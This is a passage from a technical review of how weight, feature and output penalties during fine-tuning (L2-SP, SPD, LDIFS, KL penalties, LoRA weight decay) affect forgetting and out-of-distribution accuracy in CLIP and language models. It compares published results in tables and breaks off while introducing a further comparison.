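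Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, try to describe the middle ground between a rotation and a deletion. They treat a layer's activations as a sum of many patterns, such as curvature or the colour yellow, each with its own vector φᵢ. A layer often encodes more patterns than it has units, so the vectors overlap. The capacity allocated to pattern i is

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ)².

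A pattern at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. If two patterns of length 1 are 60° apart, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the first then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5. Masip and colleagues call the first kind of loss overlap and the second fading, and argue that later layers cannot undo either. When a pattern keeps its capacity but later layers read it along the wrong direction, retraining those layers makes it usable again.

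Capacity can understate what a probe can recover. In two dimensions, a probe can still separate two patterns that are 60° apart by reading each one along a direction perpendicular to the other. Information is lost when the layer has more active patterns than dimensions, or when noise obscures a weakened pattern.

In their simple linear model, a pattern that the new task never activates receives no gradient, so plain gradient descent leaves its vector unchanged. Ordinary weight decay would still shrink the vector, but L2-SP would not. This advantage of pulling weights toward θ0 doesn't depend on how well weight distance tracks feature distance.

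Masip and colleagues looked for these effects in a real network by training a small vision transformer on five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, one after another. They tracked its patterns with a tool that describes all five stages in common terms. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell while overlap stayed fairly stable and the important patterns became weaker. When they rebuilt the old heads to follow the patterns' new directions, accuracy recovered for the first task but only slightly for the others, so they identify the fading of patterns as the main cause. However, a newly trained probe might have recovered more, because a rebuilt head is not the best possible one. They regard the results as preliminary, and the network was far smaller than CLIP.

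## Do experiments favour limiting weight, feature or output distance?

If a small weight distance protects OOD accuracy, it should do so whichever method produces it. The regularization sweeps in the SPD paper can test this. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-Base on DomainNet's clipart images with eleven strengths of L2-SP and eleven of SPD, which pulls only selected layers back toward their pretrained weights. The table shows some of the runs, with OOD accuracy averaged over photographs, sketches, paintings and quick doodles.

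| Method and strength | Weight distance | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP, 0.00001 | 0.58 | 79.8 | 41.4 |
| L2-SP, 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| L2-SP, 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| L2-SP, 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |
| SPD, 0.5 | 0.48 | 79.9 | 41.8 |
| SPD, 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |
| SPD, 2.1 | 0.31 | 81.2 | 45.7 |

Across the SPD runs, weight distance and OOD accuracy have a correlation of −0.96. Tian and colleagues see this as support for their hypothesis that moving far from θ0 harms robustness.

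The L2-SP runs don't fit that explanation. Reducing the distance to θ0 from 0.58 to 0.34 left OOD accuracy at about 41%. Across all the L2-SP runs, the correlation between distance and OOD accuracy is about 0.66, because the strongest penalties severely reduced accuracy on every domain. Among the runs that ended at least 0.34 from θ0, the correlation is almost exactly zero.

At a distance of 0.34, SPD reached 45.3% OOD accuracy and L2-SP 41.1%. This gap is probably not due to chance, because OOD accuracy varied by only 1.1 points across four runs that had almost no L2-SP penalty, or none, and ended at nearly the same distance as one another.

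A short distance therefore isn't enough to raise OOD accuracy. The strong correlation under SPD can arise because a larger λ both shortens the distance and changes which movements remain, for example by removing some of what momentum adds. Two displacements of the same length can also affect the features very differently, depending on their direction.

In other runs, too, staying closer to the pretrained weights brought little or no gain in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on photographs, L2-SP reduced the distance from 1.53 to 0.70, but OOD accuracy fell from 39.3% to 37.3%. In ImageNet tests by Chopra and colleagues, TPGM kept the weights much closer but raised OOD accuracy by only one point.

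### How the head may have affected the sweep

The SPD paper does not say how Tian and colleagues initialised the head or whether the penalties applied to it. In the run with the strongest L2-SP penalty, the weights ended only 0.03 from their starting values, yet the model classified just 27% of clipart images correctly. *Feature Protection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports 72.9% for zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16. The head in the SPD paper's sweep was therefore almost certainly not the zero-shot classifier, and was probably a new, randomly initialised one.

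If L2-SP applied to this head too, a strong penalty would have held it near its random initial values, which would explain the 27%. Li and colleagues avoided this by pulling new heads toward zero with a separate coefficient. SPD would restrain a new head much less, because an untrained head's gradients tend to keep pushing it in the same direction. Part of SPD's four-point lead at a distance of 0.34 may therefore come from a better-trained head. Rerunning the sweep with the head exempt from both penalties would show whether it does.

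In Tan and colleagues' tests, zero-shot CLIP averaged 58.7% on the four OOD domains, while the best SPD run averaged 45.8%. SPD prevented less than half of the loss caused by fine-tuning.

### LDIFS, a penalty on features

Mukhoti and colleagues compared weight and feature penalties more directly. Their setup avoids the problem with the head because their version of L2-SP penalizes changes only to the image encoder, and the head starts as either the zero-shot classifier or a linear probe. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten datasets and measured forgetting by training new linear probes on the other datasets.

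L2-SP with a linear-probed head forgot least of the six existing fine-tuning methods tested. To find out why, the model's distances from its pretrained weights and features were plotted during training. Both distances kept growing with the other methods, but with L2-SP they grew at first and then partly shrank. This is probably because the task gradient shrinks once the model fits the training data, which makes the penalty's pull relatively stronger.

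This led them to penalise the feature distance itself. Their method, LDIFS (short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space"), minimises

J(θ, w) + (λ/N) Σᵢ ‖Φθ(xᵢ) − Φθ0(xᵢ)‖²,

where the xᵢ are the training images for the new task. Φ joins the activations from five points in the encoder. At each point, ViT-B/32 has 50 vectors of 768 numbers, which LDIFS strings together into one vector of 38,400 numbers and scales to length 1.

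Because the activations are scaled to length 1, the penalty measures only changes of direction. Multiplying all the activations at one point by the same positive number does not change the penalty. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c is 2 − 2c, so if the cosine is 0.99 at all five points, the feature distance is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. With the λ of 10 that Mukhoti and colleagues used, this adds 1 to the loss.

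Earlier methods also penalised changes in features. DELTA, a 2019 method for convolutional networks, compares the feature maps of the pretrained and fine-tuned models and gives more weight to the channels that matter most for the new task. Other earlier methods compared only the last layer's features or the final outputs.

The next table compares plain fine-tuning, L2-SP and LDIFS, all starting from a linear-probed head. The last three columns show the average change in linear-probe accuracy on the other datasets, so a negative number means forgetting.

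| Fine-tuned on | New task, plain (%) | New task, L2-SP (%) | New task, LDIFS (%) | Others, plain | Others, L2-SP | Others, LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 85.0 | 83.9 | 85.3 | −0.63 | +0.47 | −0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.2 | −0.81 | +1.16 | +1.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 89.0 | −0.11 | +1.03 | +0.86 |
| DTD (textures) | 72.2 | 74.6 | 75.3 | −1.76 | +0.01 | +0.53 |
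| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98.9 | 98.2 | 98.2 | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| MNIST (written digits) | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 95.6 | 94.1 | 95.1 | −2.27 | +0.66 | +0.90 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.5 | 96.5 | 97.0 | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| ImageNet | 82.1 | 80.8 | 82.2 | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 |

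LDIFS moved the weights further than L2-SP did, but it kept the features closer to the pretrained ones and forgot less on eight of the ten tasks. Feature distance, not weight distance, therefore correctly predicts which of these two methods forgets less.

The exceptions are Stanford Cars and CIFAR-100. L2-SP's lead on Cars comes mostly from one dataset, DTD, where its probe accuracy rose by 2.4 points and LDIFS's by 0.4. (LDIFS averages +0.15 on Cars in the paper's per-dataset results, not −0.18, but L2-SP is still ahead.) On CIFAR-100, L2-SP leads by only 0.17 points, and it scored two points lower on the new task.

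Averaged over the ten tasks, accuracy on other datasets changed by −2.6 points with plain fine-tuning, +0.3 with L2-SP's weight penalty and +0.9 with LDIFS's feature penalty. L2-SP therefore achieved more than four-fifths of LDIFS's improvement over plain fine-tuning. However, L2-SP also lowered accuracy on the new task by about a point, which LDIFS did not. Mukhoti and colleagues describe a search over seven penalty strengths for LDIFS but none for L2-SP. A weaker L2-SP penalty might have recovered some accuracy on GTSRB, for instance, but with more forgetting.

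The starting head affects L2-SP more than LDIFS. With the zero-shot classifier as the head, L2-SP averaged −1.6 points on other datasets and LDIFS averaged +0.5, widening the gap from about half a point to two points. This fits the feature-distortion account, since a poorly fitted head causes large early gradients that L2-SP barely resists. LDIFS also starts with no pull, but its penalty rises quickly when small weight changes alter the features a lot.

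### Which layers and images the feature penalty needs

LDIFS preserved accuracy on other datasets less well when Mukhoti and colleagues penalised only the last layer's features. The combined feature distance over all five points also stayed large. Evidently, an encoder can keep its final features for the training images while its earlier layers change in ways that affect other images.

Penalizing feature changes on one kind of image also limited them fairly well on other kinds. During fine-tuning on EuroSAT, LDIFS computed its penalty only on satellite images, but it also gave the smallest feature distance on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. Many of the same internal features probably respond to all these kinds of image, so limiting how much they change on one kind also limits it on the others.

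The advantage of LDIFS over L2-SP also held for other pretrained models. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on ImageNet, including models trained without text, and measured how performance changed on five other datasets. All nine forgot less with LDIFS than with L2-SP and scored higher on ImageNet. The largest difference was with a ViT-Base pretrained as a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. It lost 3.0 points with L2-SP and 0.9 with LDIFS.

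The gap between L2-SP and LDIFS was larger after fine-tuning on several tasks in a row. In three sequences that began with house numbers and ended with aerial scenes, L2-SP lost 4.5, 6.1 and 0.4 points on house numbers by the end, while LDIFS lost 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2.

All these results concern forgetting of other tasks, so they don't establish that a feature penalty gives higher accuracy on the same task under a distribution shift.

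### A comparison that includes an output penalty

Yuan and colleagues tested that in 2025, with a method of their own that limits the change in the model's outputs. It makes a distorted copy x̃ of each training image x with RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotation or altered colours. It then minimises

J(θ) + (λ₁/N) Σᵢ ‖f_θ(x̃ᵢ) − f_θ0(x̃ᵢ)‖² + (λ₂/N) Σᵢ KL(f_θ(xᵢ) ‖ f_θ(x̃ᵢ)).

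The first added term is an output penalty, which keeps the model's outputs on distorted images close to those of the pretrained model. The second is a consistency loss, which encourages the fine-tuned model to give the same prediction for an image and its distorted copy and does not involve θ0.

They compared this method with L2-SP, LDIFS and four others on several versions of CLIP. The table gives ID accuracy on ImageNet, then average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch. The averages are calculated from the paper's columns, and two are half a point higher than the averages it prints.

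| Model | Plain (%) | L2-SP (%) | LDIFS (%) | Output penalty and consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 76.2 / 45.4 | 77.6 / 47.5 | 77.3 / 50.1 | 79.0 / 52.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.3 / 54.6 | 75.5 / 62.4 | 81.4 / 60.4 | 83.3 / 63.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.3 / 67.4 | 85.6 / 70.5 | 85.2 / 73.1 | 86.8 / 74.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 / 41.6 | 64.4 / 42.4 | 76.4 / 41.7 | 76.9 / 46.8 |

Yuan and colleagues' method came first on both measures with every model. LDIFS beat L2-SP on OOD accuracy by about 2.6 points with ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, but the two were nearly equal with the ResNet-50.

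The ViT-B/16 row is harder to interpret because L2-SP has higher OOD accuracy than LDIFS but ID accuracy six points lower. The penalty was evidently much stronger, relative to the task, than with ViT-B/32, where L2-SP improved ID accuracy. With the ResNet-50, L2-SP lowered ID accuracy by 12 points. Each cell reports the result for only one penalty strength, so the table can't separate the effect of penalising weights from the effect of penalising them too heavily.

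The comparison with other methods may also be unfair to LDIFS. Yuan and colleagues' formula for LDIFS includes only the encoder's final features. If their code also used only those features, they tested the variant that Mukhoti and colleagues had found to be weaker.

Results on iWildCam, the wildlife photographs, depend on the model too. The next table gives accuracy on new cameras, followed by macro F1.

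| Model | Plain (%) | L2-SP (%) | LDIFS (%) | Output penalty and consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.2 / 20.4 | 68.9 / 28.7 | 65.2 / 22.3 | 72.5 / 32.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.1 / 22.3 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 74.3 / 34.4 | 78.3 / 39.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 76.3 / 45.4 | 74.5 / 35.2 | 76.7 / 39.8 | 77.8 / 43.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.1 / 15.4 | 63.5 / 17.4 | 69.2 / 27.2 | 69.4 / 29.1 |

L2-SP beat LDIFS with ViT-B/32 and lost to it with the other three models. With ViT-L/14, every penalty in the table lowered macro F1, and L2-SP lowered it by ten points.

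Preserved knowledge probably doesn't explain the large gains on this benchmark, because zero-shot CLIP does so badly on it that there is little reason to copy its answers. The gains may instead come from general regularization and, in Yuan and colleagues' method, from the distorted images. The settings for plain fine-tuning may also have suited the smaller models badly, since it did much better with ViT-L/14.

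On FMoW, a satellite image dataset that tests models on later years and unfamiliar countries, L2-SP was again too strong, scoring 3.6 to 11.1 points below plain fine-tuning on OOD data. LDIFS stayed within a point of plain fine-tuning, and Yuan and colleagues' method gained one to two points or slightly more.

Another test also used EuroSAT for fine-tuning, as Mukhoti and colleagues did, but measured zero-shot accuracy on other tasks. With ViT-B/32, average accuracy on six other datasets fell by 3.5 points with plain fine-tuning, 2.6 with L2-SP and 0.9 with LDIFS, and rose by 0.4 with the new method. This order favours limiting output distance over feature distance, and feature distance over weight distance. However, the learning rate was a hundredth of the one Mukhoti and colleagues used, and the results leave out accuracy on EuroSAT itself, so a method may have preserved accuracy on the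 other datasets by learning very little.

### Problems with the random-perturbation test

Yuan and colleagues also support output penalties with the experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which they moved pretrained models along random directions. They describe the movements as equal in size but report the sizes inconsistently. The main text gives 2% of the weight norm. The appendix gives 0.0004 for directions derived from the weights and 0.1 to 1.0 for the others, and it also includes a separate comparison that uses 0.0004 for all of them.

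Even equal distances would not settle the question, because a change of 0.0004 in the weights and a change of 0.0004 in the outputs are in different units. The output change is by definition a tiny change in what the model does, so it is unsurprising that the model stayed accurate. Random directions are also a poor guide to fine-tuning, which follows the gradient of a particular task.

### Comparing penalties at equal ID accuracy

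Unlike Yuan and colleagues, Tan and colleagues tested a range of penalty strengths. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with five strengths of L2-SP and four of a plain output penalty, ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ0(x)‖², without a consistency loss. Such output penalties are a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to match another's predictions.

The two studies are unusually easy to compare because both used ten epochs and the same learning rate, and their zero-shot averages on the four ImageNet variants are nearly identical (59.5% and 59.4%). In the table of their combined results, OOD accuracy is again the average over ImageNet-V2, R, A and Sketch, calculated from each paper's columns.

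| Penalty and strength | Source | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tan and colleagues | 81.5 | 54.7 |
| None | Yuan and colleagues | 81.3 | 54.6 |
| L2-SP, 0.1 | Tan and colleagues | 76.9 | 62.7 |
| L2-SP | Yuan and colleagues | 75.5 | 62.4 |
| L2-SP, 0.01 | Tan and colleagues | 81.8 | 60.3 |
| LDIFS | Yuan and colleagues | 81.4 | 60.4 |
| Output, 0.003 | Tan and colleagues | 82.5 | 63.6 |
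| Output, 0.001 | Tan and colleagues | 83.1 | 61.9 |
| Output and consistency | Yuan and colleagues | 83.3 | 63.0 |

L2-SP and LDIFS have practically the same OOD accuracy when their ID accuracy is nearly the same, so the large difference between them in Yuan and colleagues' ViT-B/16 results is mostly due to a difference in penalty strength. The output penalty's OOD accuracy is about three points higher than L2-SP's, and its ID accuracy is slightly higher.

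The size of this advantage depends on how the penalty strength is chosen. Choosing the strength with the best ID accuracy gives 0.01 for L2-SP and 0.001 for the output penalty. At those strengths, the output penalty leads by 1.6 points of OOD accuracy and 1.3 points of ID accuracy.

The sweep also adds to the suspicion that L2-SP made practically no difference in the earlier ImageNet tests because the penalty was too weak. In Tan and colleagues' runs, OOD accuracy averaged over the same four variants and ObjectNet (photographs of household objects in unusual positions) was 53.8% without a penalty. With L2-SP, it was 53.7% at a strength of 0.0001, 54.9% at 0.001 and 59.0% at 0.01. The TPGM and FTP papers used strengths of at most 0.001, though the same strength can have different effects in different setups.

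Weight-based methods can almost match the output penalty in this comparison. With a mixing ratio of 0.6, WiSE-FT reached 82.4% on ImageNet and 61.9% on the five OOD sets, compared with 82.5% and 62.2% for the output penalty. With a ratio of 0.4, it had the highest OOD accuracy of all, 63.5%, with 80.5% on ImageNet. WiSE-FT reduces the weight distance without using any outputs. Unlike L2-SP, it starts from fully fine-tuned weights and moves them back toward the pretrained ones.

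Tan and colleagues' second experiment, on DomainNet photographs, also favours the output penalty over L2-SP but is less reliable. The output penalty averaged 55.2% on the other domains and L2-SP 51.5%, with ID accuracy near 99% for both. Other papers report ID accuracy between 82% and 87% for this domain, so the 99% was probably measured partly on training images. The L2-SP results for strengths of 0.1 and 0.01 are also identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

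They did show that fine-tuning damages the features as well as the head. They saved checkpoints during training and trained a new linear probe on the sketch domain for each one. The probes' accuracy fell as fine-tuning continued, which a rotation of the final features alone could not have caused.

### Which part of the output method helps?

Yuan and colleagues' method combines an output penalty with a consistency loss, so its success alone isn't evidence for limiting output distance. They tested each part separately but reported the results inconsistently. According to the text, the consistency loss alone gave ViT-B/32 an OOD accuracy of 48.5%, below the zero-shot model's 49.8%, and the output penalty alone recovered the zero-shot level. The labels are reversed in the appendix table, which lists 48.5% for the output penalty and 51.7% for the consistency loss.

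Tan and colleagues' results make the text's version more likely. For ViT-B/16, the two disputed results are 83.1% ID with 58.8% OOD, and 82.7% ID with 62.7% OOD. Their output penalty alone gave 82.5% ID and 63.6% OOD, which is close to the second pair. A loss that never refers to the pretrained model would also be unlikely to raise OOD accuracy above the zero-shot level. If the text is right, the output penalty accounts for most of the gain on ImageNet, and the consistency loss adds less than a point.

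The success of output penalties seems at odds with LDIFS, which needed features from several layers. The two findings concern different abilities, however. When the head is a fixed matrix W, a change Δh in the final features changes the outputs by WΔh, and the output penalty becomes

‖WΔh‖² = Δhᵀ(WᵀW)Δh.

An output penalty is a feature penalty that gives more weight to the directions the head uses. If there are two features and the head uses only the first, the output penalty leaves the second free to change, whereas LDIFS would penalize changes to both. This freedom helps the model fit the new task, and it doesn't harm OOD accuracy if the shifted images have the same classes. But a different task may need the second feature, and a linear probe for that task would reveal the loss. An output penalty is therefore a natural choice for protecting the same task under a shift, and a feature penalty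 on several layers for protecting other tasks. No study has yet compared all the penalties, with equal tuning, on both OOD accuracy and linear-probe accuracy on other tasks.

### The costs of using data

The main argument for weight penalties is that they take little computation and need no inputs. A feature or output penalty has to run the pretrained model on every batch. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, a normal training step is equivalent to three forward passes, and running the pretrained model makes it four. Yuan and colleagues' full method also trains on the distorted copies, which brings the total to about seven.

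Storing the pretrained model's results in advance avoids the extra pass, but this works only if each image stays the same in every epoch, so it can't be combined with random distortions. At 32-bit precision, the class scores for ImageNet take up about 5 gigabytes, while LDIFS's 192,000 numbers per image take up nearly a terabyte.

A penalty computed from data can also preserve mistakes. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that LDIFS may carry the pretrained model's biases into the fine-tuned one. L2-SP can do this too, but an output penalty directly discourages departures from the pretrained model's outputs on every training image, including those the pretrained model gets wrong.

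### Comparisons from 2026

The 2026 paper *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* compares a simple L2 penalty on CLIP's features with a more elaborate method that uses a sparse autoencoder to break the features into separate patterns. The simple penalty preserved performance on other datasets about as well. When the new task was DTD, it also reached 79.0% accuracy on that task, compared with 77.8% for standard fine-tuning.

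*Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) compares feature and output penalties when training CLIP ViT-B/16 on dog images to agree with the judgments of a larger vision-language model. Before training, this agreement, called "fidelity", was 0.28, and average zero-shot accuracy on other tasks was 61.8%. With a KL penalty on the outputs, fidelity rose to 0.79 and zero-shot accuracy was 62.3%. With a squared penalty on the features, fidelity reached only 0.71 at the weakest of four strengths, and the strongest prevented almost all learning.

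Those squared-penalty runs may only show that the strengths tried were too high. The run that penalized absolute differences between features is a better test, because its fidelity was close to the KL penalty's. Its zero-shot accuracy was 58.7%, 3.6 points lower than with the KL penalty. The output penalty therefore preserved more of CLIP's zero-shot ability at similar success on the new task, which is expected when retention is measured from outputs.

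## Does weight distance predict forgetting in language models?

Researchers usually measure forgetting in a language model as the drop in its scores on general benchmarks, or the rise in its loss on general text, after fine-tuning on narrower data. In image models, weight distance did not reliably predict forgetting. L2-SP is also harder to use with large language models because it needs a second copy of billions of weights, though LoRA removes the need for that copy.

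### Weight decay under LoRA

With LoRA, a layer's weight matrix is the frozen W₀ plus the product of the two small trained matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank r is 16, then B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins at W₀, and the layer's weight distance is the L2 norm of BA. Weight decay on A and B therefore pulls the model toward θ0.

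This pull differs from L2-SP. If the update is δ = ba, where a and b are single numbers, weight decay adds (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss. For a given δ, this penalty is smallest when a and b have the same size, where it equals λ|δ|. L2-SP would instead add (λ/2)δ².

For matrices, the singular values σᵢ take the place of |δ|. They measure how strongly BA stretches its inputs along each of its main directions. The cheapest way to build a given BA costs

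λ Σᵢ σᵢ,

whereas L2-SP would charge (λ/2) Σᵢ σᵢ². The sum of the singular values is called the nuclear norm. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) gives this equivalence for LoRA, with the added condition that the rank of BA cannot exceed r. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) proves that the gap between the two penalties closes exponentially fast, so the equivalence matters well before training ends.

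The nuclear norm favours updates that use few directions. An update with a single singular value of 5 has the same L2 norm as one with singular values of 3 and 4, so both get the same L2-SP penalty. Under LoRA's decay, the penalty is 5λ for the first and 7λ for the second. LoRA's decay can also remove small changes completely. Suppose the task loss is half the squared distance from BA to a matrix with singular values of 4 and 0.4, and λ = 0.5. L2-SP shrinks both values by a third, to 2.67 and 0.27. LoRA's decay subtracts 0.5 from the first and sets the second to zero, leaving 3.5 and 0. LoRA's decay therefore restrains a large change along one direction less than L2-SP does, even if that change causes the forgetting.

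The equivalence assumes that the penalty is part of the loss. AdamW applies decay as a separate step that multiplies both A and B by 1 − ηλ, and therefore their product by (1 − ηλ)². *LoRA-Muon* (2026) corrects this by multiplying each matrix by √(1 − ηλ) instead. Another option is to penalise the squared L2 norm of the product, which would match L2-SP. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) found that this gave better image classifiers than ordinary decay, but did not test fine-tuning from pretrained weights.

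### SPD on LLaMA

Tian and colleagues used the same idea to run SPD, their selective pull toward θ0, without storing a copy of θ0. They applied SPD to A and B separately, with zero as the target. In 2024, they fine-tuned the 2023 language model LLaMA-7B on training data from eight commonsense reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy on those benchmarks was 74.7% with AdamW and 77.8% with SPD. For the 13-billion-parameter version, it was 80.5% with AdamW and 82.2% with SPD.

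These results measure accuracy on the tasks the models were trained for, not how much they forgot. Tian and colleagues also took the AdamW scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the baseline, so differences in setup could account for some of the gain.

### KL divergence and weight change as predictors

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared several possible predictors of forgetting. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on answers from elsewhere. Their explanation was the KL divergence between the original model's output probabilities π₀ and the fine-tuned model's π, averaged over inputs x from the new task:

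KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x)/π(y|x)].

Suppose a question has two correct answers and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. If fine-tuning changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the model is just as accurate, but the KL divergence between the two models rises from 0 to 0.51.

The comparison needed many training runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a small three-layer network. They pretrained it on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting on the clothing. The digit task was to tell even from odd. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many different solutions were equally accurate. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting. The curve's R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that it explains.

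| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Feature change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Feature change, L2 | 0.55 |

Weight change predicted forgetting about as well as feature change did, but far less well than KL divergence. The L2 distance between output probabilities did no better than the weight measures, so measuring outputs is not enough to predict forgetting well. The comparison leaves out plain L2 weight distance, which L2-SP and most of the projection methods control.

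Shenfeld and colleagues followed the correlations with an experiment. They worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy on the digit task with the smallest possible KL divergence, then used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

The evidence from language models is weaker. For Qwen 2.5 3B fine-tuned on mathematics, science questions and tool use, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. The R² values for weight change come only from the small network. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets (a linear R² of 0.27). It estimated the divergence from 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation, but a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

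### Forgetting in the output embeddings

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for the weights responsible for forgetting. They trained pretrained language models on 40 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Korean text and measured how much the loss rose on English text and code. In each run, they froze one group of weights at its pretrained values. If forgetting fell, changes to that group had contributed to it.

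Han and colleagues sorted the weights into bands by the typical size of their gradients, as recorded by the Adam optimizer. The most important group was the lowest band of the output embeddings, a matrix at the end of the model with one row per token. The dot product of a token's row with the model's final features gives that token's score. Freezing this band removed 31% to 51% of forgetting in five of six models, without reducing what the models learned about Korean.

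Freezing the same band in the body of the network, between the input and output embeddings, changed forgetting by less than 3% in those five models. That band contains most of the output embeddings but only about 1% of the body, so Han and colleagues also compared freezing equal numbers of weights in the body and the output embeddings. Freezing the body weights then removed 0.4% to 12.3% of forgetting.

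Freezing the body weights that had larger gradients reduced forgetting by as much as 57% in one model, but it also reduced that model's new learning by 13.5%. These weights seem to hold both old and new abilities, while the rows for tokens rare in the Korean text contribute little to the new task.

Those rows move because of the way Adam scales gradients. If a token never appears in the new text, the gradient for its row is

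p h,

where p is the small probability that the model gives the token and h is the vector of final features. Each step therefore lowers the token's score slightly, and no example pushes it back up. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size plus ε, normally 10⁻⁸, so a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ produces a step of 0.91 times the learning rate, nearly as large as the step from a steady gradient a thousand times bigger. Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone, which would cut this step to about 0.001 times the learning rate.

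Under Adam, a row for an unused English token can move as far as weights that are learning Korean. Both movements add equally to weight distance, although the first causes forgetting and the second is useful.

### What a uniform penalty costs

Han and colleagues tested this directly by adding an L2 penalty toward θ0 when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean. The table compares the penalty with other methods that need no old data.

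| Method | Forgetting removed (%) | Change in new learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty, strength 10 | 11.2 | −1.3 |
| L2 penalty, strength 30 | 29.3 | −4.4 |
| L2 penalty, strength 100 | 64.3 | −15.4 |
| KL penalty on the Korean text | 96.5 | −95.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 12.0 | −27.1 |
| Larger ε for the output embeddings | 69.5 | +0.4 |

The L2 penalty reduced forgetting, but it also reduced new learning. The trade-off was better with another model, OLMo-2-1B, when 1% of the training text was old data. In that setting, a penalty strength of 10 removed 42% of the remaining forgetting and reduced new learning by 3%, while the larger ε removed 58% without reducing new learning.

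The failure of the KL penalty need not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that forgetting is predicted by the quantity this penalty directly limits. Their digit task had many equally accurate solutions, some of them close to the original model, whereas learning Korean requires the model to change its predictions on Korean text, which the penalty discourages.

The way the L2 penalty is applied in Adam could also matter, because a penalty added to the loss pulls hardest on the weights with the smallest gradients. With a coefficient of 0.001, a weight with a steady task gradient of 10⁻⁸ would settle 10⁻⁵ from its pretrained value, while one with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁵ could move 0.01. In principle, an L2 penalty in the loss could hold the rows of unused tokens in place without restricting the rest of the model much.

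LoRA's result also depended heavily on keeping the output embeddings frozen, as LoRA normally does. When Han and colleagues trained them too, forgetting rose 23-fold, from a loss increase of 0.12 to 2.82. The low rank of the other updates also helps, at least at the high learning rates that LoRA uses. Freezing TinyLlama's output embeddings without using LoRA did not prevent severe forgetting at such a rate.

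The weights responsible for forgetting can vary with the fine-tuning data. In two Pythia models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and responses, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% in one model and 40% in the other. A distance that counted changes to the output embeddings more heavily would therefore suit the Korean task but not Alpaca.

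### Moving closer to θ0 can increase forgetting

Han and colleagues also edited the models after training. In three models trained on Korean, 66% to 80% of the squared distance moved by the absent tokens' rows was along a single shared direction. Removing the movement in that direction brought the rows much closer to θ0 but changed forgetting by less than 10%. Removing the rest of the movement instead also brought the rows closer to θ0, but it increased forgetting by 60% to 139%.

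They interpret the smaller part of the weights' movement as correcting for the larger part. If so, selectively pulling weights back after training can remove the correction and leave the damage from the larger part. Limiting the movement during training might still help, because there would be less to correct.

### Another direct test of an L2 penalty

Few studies so far have tested L2-SP in language-model fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an L2 penalty toward the pretrained weights as a baseline for its method, FINCH. FINCH makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the recent training loss, so the model takes smaller steps when the loss is high.

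They fine-tuned two models on facts about fictional authors, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician. Each cell below gives the score on the new task, then the average change across four general benchmarks, in points. The Galician score is how often a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's language to the original model's, adjusted for ties.

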